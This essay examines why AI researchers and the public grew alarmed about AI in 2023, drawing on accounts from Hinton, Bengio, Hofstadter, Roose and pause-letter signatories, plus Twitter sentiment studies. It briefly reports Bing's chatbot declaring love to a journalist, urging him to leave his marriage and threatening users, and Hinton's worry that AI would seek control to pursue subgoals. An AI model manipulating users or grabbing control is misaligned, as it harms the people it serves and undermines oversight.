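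Neither of Hinton's reasons involves ChatGPT. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT came out. Hinton didn't tell Lazarus whether he had given PaLM a joke himself or only read its explanation of one. If he only read it, one of the best-known changes of mind of 2023 began with second-hand observation.

Hinton did mention GPT-4 two days after the Times article, in a talk that Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that models like it were starting to do commonsense reasoning. But his main worry was that somebody would let such systems set their own subgoals, and they would soon find that getting more control helps with almost any goal. Users can see a chatbot reason, but his worry about control concerned systems that act on their own.

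Bengio gives the fullest account, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book warning that people could lose control of highly capable AI. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him more and more. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main thing missing. He now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

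Bengio had worked for over two years on a new way to give neural networks this kind of reasoning, and GPT-4 seemed to have acquired some of it merely from more computing power and more or better data. That gave him a reason for surprise that most users lacked. The translator, for example, could have read the same answers without learning how hard they had been to achieve.

Bengio's account is a good example of the mixed explanation, with the warning coming first. Russell's argument began to trouble him only when ChatGPT undermined his reason for setting it aside. Other people's opinions play a smaller part. He credits Hinton with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, but Hinton gave that talk in May, after Bengio had signed the pause letter in March. In another essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he would really like someone to convince him that there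 is no need to worry.

### Hofstadter, Roose and the Microsoft researchers

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gave his opinion of AI publicly both before and after he changed his mind. In The Economist in June 2022, he described nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. It answered one by saying that the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and he concluded that it had no idea how clueless it was. A year later he told a podcast interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He attributed this to the general progress of AI systems, which could do things he had thought such simple designs never would. He remained critical of particular answers, and that same summer he complained in The Atlantic about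 how badly GPT-4 had imitated his own writing.

Kevin Roose changed his mind about Microsoft's new Bing within a week of writing in his column that it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He talked to its chatbot for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self", an idea he took from the psychologist Carl Jung. The chatbot told him it loved him. Afterwards he wrote that he no longer saw factual errors as the biggest problem with such programs, and worried more that they would learn to influence people, perhaps persuading some of them to do harm. This is the clearest case of worry that came from first-hand use, though the worry was about manipulation rather than extinction. It fits the evidence, since the chatbot had just tried to talk him out of his marriage.

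Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft probably tested GPT-4 more thoroughly than anyone else who wrote about it in spring 2023. They used a pre-release version and described their tests that March in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They asked it, for example, to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the same version.

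After all that use, they still did not know whether GPT-4 was dangerous. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) recount that Russell asked Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed its own goals and was acting on them, and that Bubeck answered, "We have no idea".

Other people tried the same tools and were not alarmed. In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors dismissed ChatGPT's intelligence in the New York Times. One of them had asked it whether making Mars habitable for humans would be moral, and it declined to take a side. Their case relied mainly on a theory of how people learn language, so the exchange probably illustrated their opinion more than it formed it. Lazar and colleagues, who objected to the extinction statement, also relied on arguments and didn't mention using the tools themselves. They accepted that AI had leapt forward in 2023 and that this had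 perhaps made a future rogue system more likely, but they thought that people misusing AI would do comparable harm much sooner.

The table sorts the accounts of the people who became more worried or more impressed by what they credited.

| Person | Something a system did | An argument | Other people's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | PaLM explained a joke, and GPT-4 showed some common sense | Copies share what they learn, and control helps with any goal | Not credited |
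| Bengio | ChatGPT and then GPT-4 did far better than he expected | Nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI controllable | Hinton's talk, after he had signed the letter |
| Hofstadter | Language models as a whole improved much faster than he expected | Simple designs did what he thought needed complex ones | Not a main reason |
| Roose | Bing's chatbot declared its love for him | Such programs could persuade people to do harm | Not credited |
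| Bubeck and colleagues | GPT-4 did well on a wide range of new tasks | Broad ability of this kind amounts to early AGI | Not credited |

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, most of them among the first to sign. Thirty-seven (26%) responded, and 21 signatories spoke to them in person. The paper was coursework and was not peer-reviewed. The interviewees approved how it represented them, which probably made the quotations fair but may also have made their reasons look neater than they were.

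Hardly any of the signatories the students interviewed expected a six-month pause. They signed to slow developers down, to prompt regulators to act and to make the public pay attention. One told the students that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They worried about misinformation, fraud, weapons, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies gaining too much power. Most mentioned lost jobs.

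The paper doesn't report any signatory citing their own experience of GPT-4 as a motive, but the questionnaire didn't ask whether they had used a chatbot. Its 20 items covered how people had first heard of the letter, why they had signed and what made them nervous about AI. A few comments suggest some contact with the tools. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student, felt "vaguely threatened" because he writes and does mathematics, and AI could already automate much creative work. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who had run a large automation project, said he had never before felt that technology seriously threatened jobs. Either could have reached his view by using GPT-4 or by watching others use it.

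The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter had about two weeks at most to use GPT-4, unless they had early access, because OpenAI released it on 14 March. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute approached hundreds of researchers weeks before it published the letter.

Other people's names did influence some signatories. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he signed because its main signatories gave it "a potential for public impact". Economists would not call this an informational cascade, because he did not infer from the other names that the letter was right.

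In the office example, everyone who signed thought danger was more likely than not. The real signers meant something closer to "people should talk about this". A newspaper reader would have been badly wrong to count their signatures as hundreds of votes for the view that AI might end humanity, but right to see them as a sign of broad unease among experts.

### What early users posted

Ordinary users also recorded their reactions, mainly on Twitter. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022), in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, collected 10,732 tweets about ChatGPT from 5 to 7 December 2022, about a week after its release and long before the open letters. Software sorted the tweets into nine topics. The researchers then read 100 tweets on each topic, and two people labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral.

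| Topic | Negative tweets | Typical complaint or fear |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 32% | Students will hand in its essays and learn nothing |
| Testing it with questions | 22% | It gives wrong answers with complete confidence |
| The chatbot's intelligence | 20% | It could help terrorists and hackers, or cause unemployment |
| Future careers | 16% | It will take programmers' and managers' jobs |
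| Search engines | 15% | Its information is unreliable |
| Handling of language | 14% | Its writing is shallow and spreads misinformation |
| Business | 5% | None singled out |

In the other two topics, 81% of tweets about software development and 92% of tweets about entertainment were positive. Across all nine topics, about 15% of the labelled tweets were negative. The share expressing fear must have been lower, because many of the negative tweets were complaints, such as one from a student whose chemistry answers were in the wrong units. The sample had only 100 tweets per topic, so the true share for education, measured at 32%, could easily be anywhere from 23% to 41%.

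Extinction was not one of the nine topics. If trying ChatGPT had been enough to make people fear for humanity, some sign of that fear should have appeared in that first week, when many people were using the program before they had heard the prominent warnings. The fears in the tweets were mostly about things a user could test in a single session. However, Haque and colleagues collected any tweet containing "ChatGPT", so some came from people passing on news, such as one reporting that the programmers' forum Stack Overflow had banned the chatbot's answers.

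Later samples look similar. In *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months*, Leiter and colleagues (2023) used software to classify tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral, from ChatGPT's release until about mid-February. Most were neutral. Roughly 100,000 were positive and 60,000, fewer than one in five of the total, were negative.

Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, had by far the largest sample, about 3.07 million tweets from 1.08 million users. The tweets run from January 2019 to 26 March 2023, just before the pause letter became news. People in most occupations were more positive in tweets about generative AI than in their usual tweets. Illustrators were much more negative than any other group, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without asking. An illustrator can't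 learn that by using an image generator, although seeing it imitate her style might make her angrier about it.

The researchers also took 100 users from each of 30 occupations and compared their tweets about AI in the 60 days before and after they first mentioned a generative AI tool. The users tweeted about AI more often afterwards, but overall they became neither more positive nor more negative. Sentiment rose by a statistically significant amount in three occupations (illustrators, content creators and data scientists). With 30 occupations and the usual 5% threshold, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

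This is the closest the Twitter studies come to testing the own-use explanation, and the result does not support it. However, many people tweet about things they have only read about, so a first tweet about ChatGPT may not mark a first use of it. Software also scored the sentiment of each tweet, and it might well rate one that expressed both amazement and alarm as positive.

Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI makes people more positive, because people in occupations with higher "AI exposure scores" posted more positive tweets. These scores measure how much AI could affect the tasks in an occupation, not whether anyone in it has used a chatbot. The correlation was 0.71, but without the illustrators it fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant.

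The study also shows how much people could see of ChatGPT without using it themselves. The researchers extracted prompts from 93,623 screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted. The largest groups of similar prompts included raps, poems, recipes, translations and questions about Covid vaccines. Tweets were least positive when the prompts concerned Covid or AI itself, but most people shared something more cheerful. Most of those who encountered ChatGPT through other people's screenshots that winter would therefore have seen a clever, entertaining tool.

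Twitter posts are better evidence of how people felt about AI than of why they felt that way. Pollsters can ask people for their reasons in open-ended questions, but the best-known answers predate ChatGPT. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why. Their most common reasons were lost jobs (19%) and surveillance, hacking or loss of privacy (16%). If Pew had repeated the question in August 2023, it could have counted how many people mentioned something a chatbot had done and how many mentioned a warning about AI.

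### How well people know their own reasons

Even good answers to such a question would not settle the matter, because people can be wrong about why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what could plausibly have caused them, as an onlooker would.

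Someone who had read 40 headlines about AI and then had one eerie conversation with a chatbot would probably credit the conversation for their concern, because it makes a better story and few people like to admit to following a crowd. Experts may similarly tend to credit arguments, because changing their minds for good reasons is part of their job. Self-reports are therefore likely to understate the influence of other people's alarm, and the "not credited" entries in the table of accounts are weak evidence that it had none. Hinton told Lazarus that he talked regularly with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and his former student, who was "quite concerned". Hinton didn't say that Sutskever's concern had affected him, but it could have.

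People's reports still have some value. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people describe fairly accurately what is on their minds at the time, and go wrong mainly when they explain it later. By that standard, a tweet from December 2022 is a better record of a user's reaction than an interview from the following summer. Published opinions are better still. Hofstadter's article about GPT-3 and Roose's praise for Bing show what each believed before he changed his mind, without relying on his memory.

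Later accounts can also differ from one another. According to Time, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He wrote in his own essay that he first looked for its mistakes and that his concern grew gradually. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. The New York Times reported that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work, yet he told Lazarus the same day, "I don't really have regrets". He also gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google: his age, his wish to praise Google more credibly from outside, and the self-censorship that comes with working for any company. Many readers probably saw his departure simply as a protest.

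The people whose accounts survive are not typical either. An AI researcher who tried GPT-4 and did not change their mind had no story to offer a journalist. Struckman and Kupiec did speak to a retired Microsoft executive who had not signed the letter, but they approached signatories, so they had no comparison group of researchers who had used the same models and declined to sign. Specialists also notice different things. New Statesman quoted Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, who said that for most of his 17-year career progress had been so slow that talk of human-level AI hardly made sense. That experience let him recognize a sudden acceleration. Most of the public lacked it, and someone who first encountered AI in 2023 could not tell from ChatGPT alone how quickly it was improving.

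### How an expert's evidence reached the public

The public hears an expert's alarm but not necessarily the private evidence behind it. How much evidence that alarm still provides depends partly on how people heard about it.

Suppose 1,000 experts try GPT-4, and each has a 10% chance of coming away alarmed if AI is dangerous and a 2% chance if it is safe. If an expert chosen at random is alarmed, the odds that AI is dangerous rise fivefold. But if a newspaper goes looking for an alarmed expert, its article is almost no evidence of danger, because about 20 of the 1,000 would be alarmed even if AI were safe. You would learn much more from the total number of alarmed experts, which would be about 100 if AI is dangerous and 20 if it is safe, but only if you also knew how many had tried GPT-4.

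Hinton's case falls between these two. Reporters sought him out because he was eminent, but an eminent researcher who remained calm would have got much less coverage. His alarm does carry extra weight because it counted against the value of his own work. For most of his career he had believed the brain was better than anything he was building.

Reasons can remain more useful as evidence than conclusions when people pass them on, because listeners can judge reasons for themselves. Anyone who read about PaLM and the joke could paste a joke into ChatGPT that evening and see whether it understood. The result would give that reader a private signal in addition to the expert's alarm. She could also think through the argument about copies sharing what they learn, although she would have to trust Hinton about how networks do it.

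Many reports gave only the conclusion. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Fortune (2023) repeated the quotation on 4 May, as did Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Four days later, Fortune reported that the rapper Snoop Dogg had referred to Hinton's claim that AI is "not safe". Someone who saw all of these reports would have encountered Hinton's judgment several times, with less of his reasoning in the last report than in the first. The laboratory experiments suggest that many people would have counted his judgment more than once.

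People can misread a number in the same way. When Lazarus pressed him on how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, Hinton first declined to say, then offered what he called a very sloppy version of an idea from the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that if you understand very little about which of two things will happen, you should say 50%. A reader who remembered only the 50% would have mistaken his admission of ignorance for a finding.

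The May statement on extinction was one sentence long and gave no reasons. About ten weeks later, Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to write the statement and collect signatures for it, gave reasons in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend, and that competition pushes companies to release systems too early. They also reported Hinton's new forecast that AI could broadly surpass people within five to 20 years. Bengio gave almost the same range, but the two men had long worked in the same field and were judging the same generation of models, so their forecasts were not independent.

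Experts also drew on evidence from the public. Brauner and Chan's essay cited Bing's chatbot, which had threatened and insulted users in February, as an example of a rushed release. A reader unsettled by those conversations at the time could have taken the essay as expert confirmation, although on this point the experts were relying on the same conversations.
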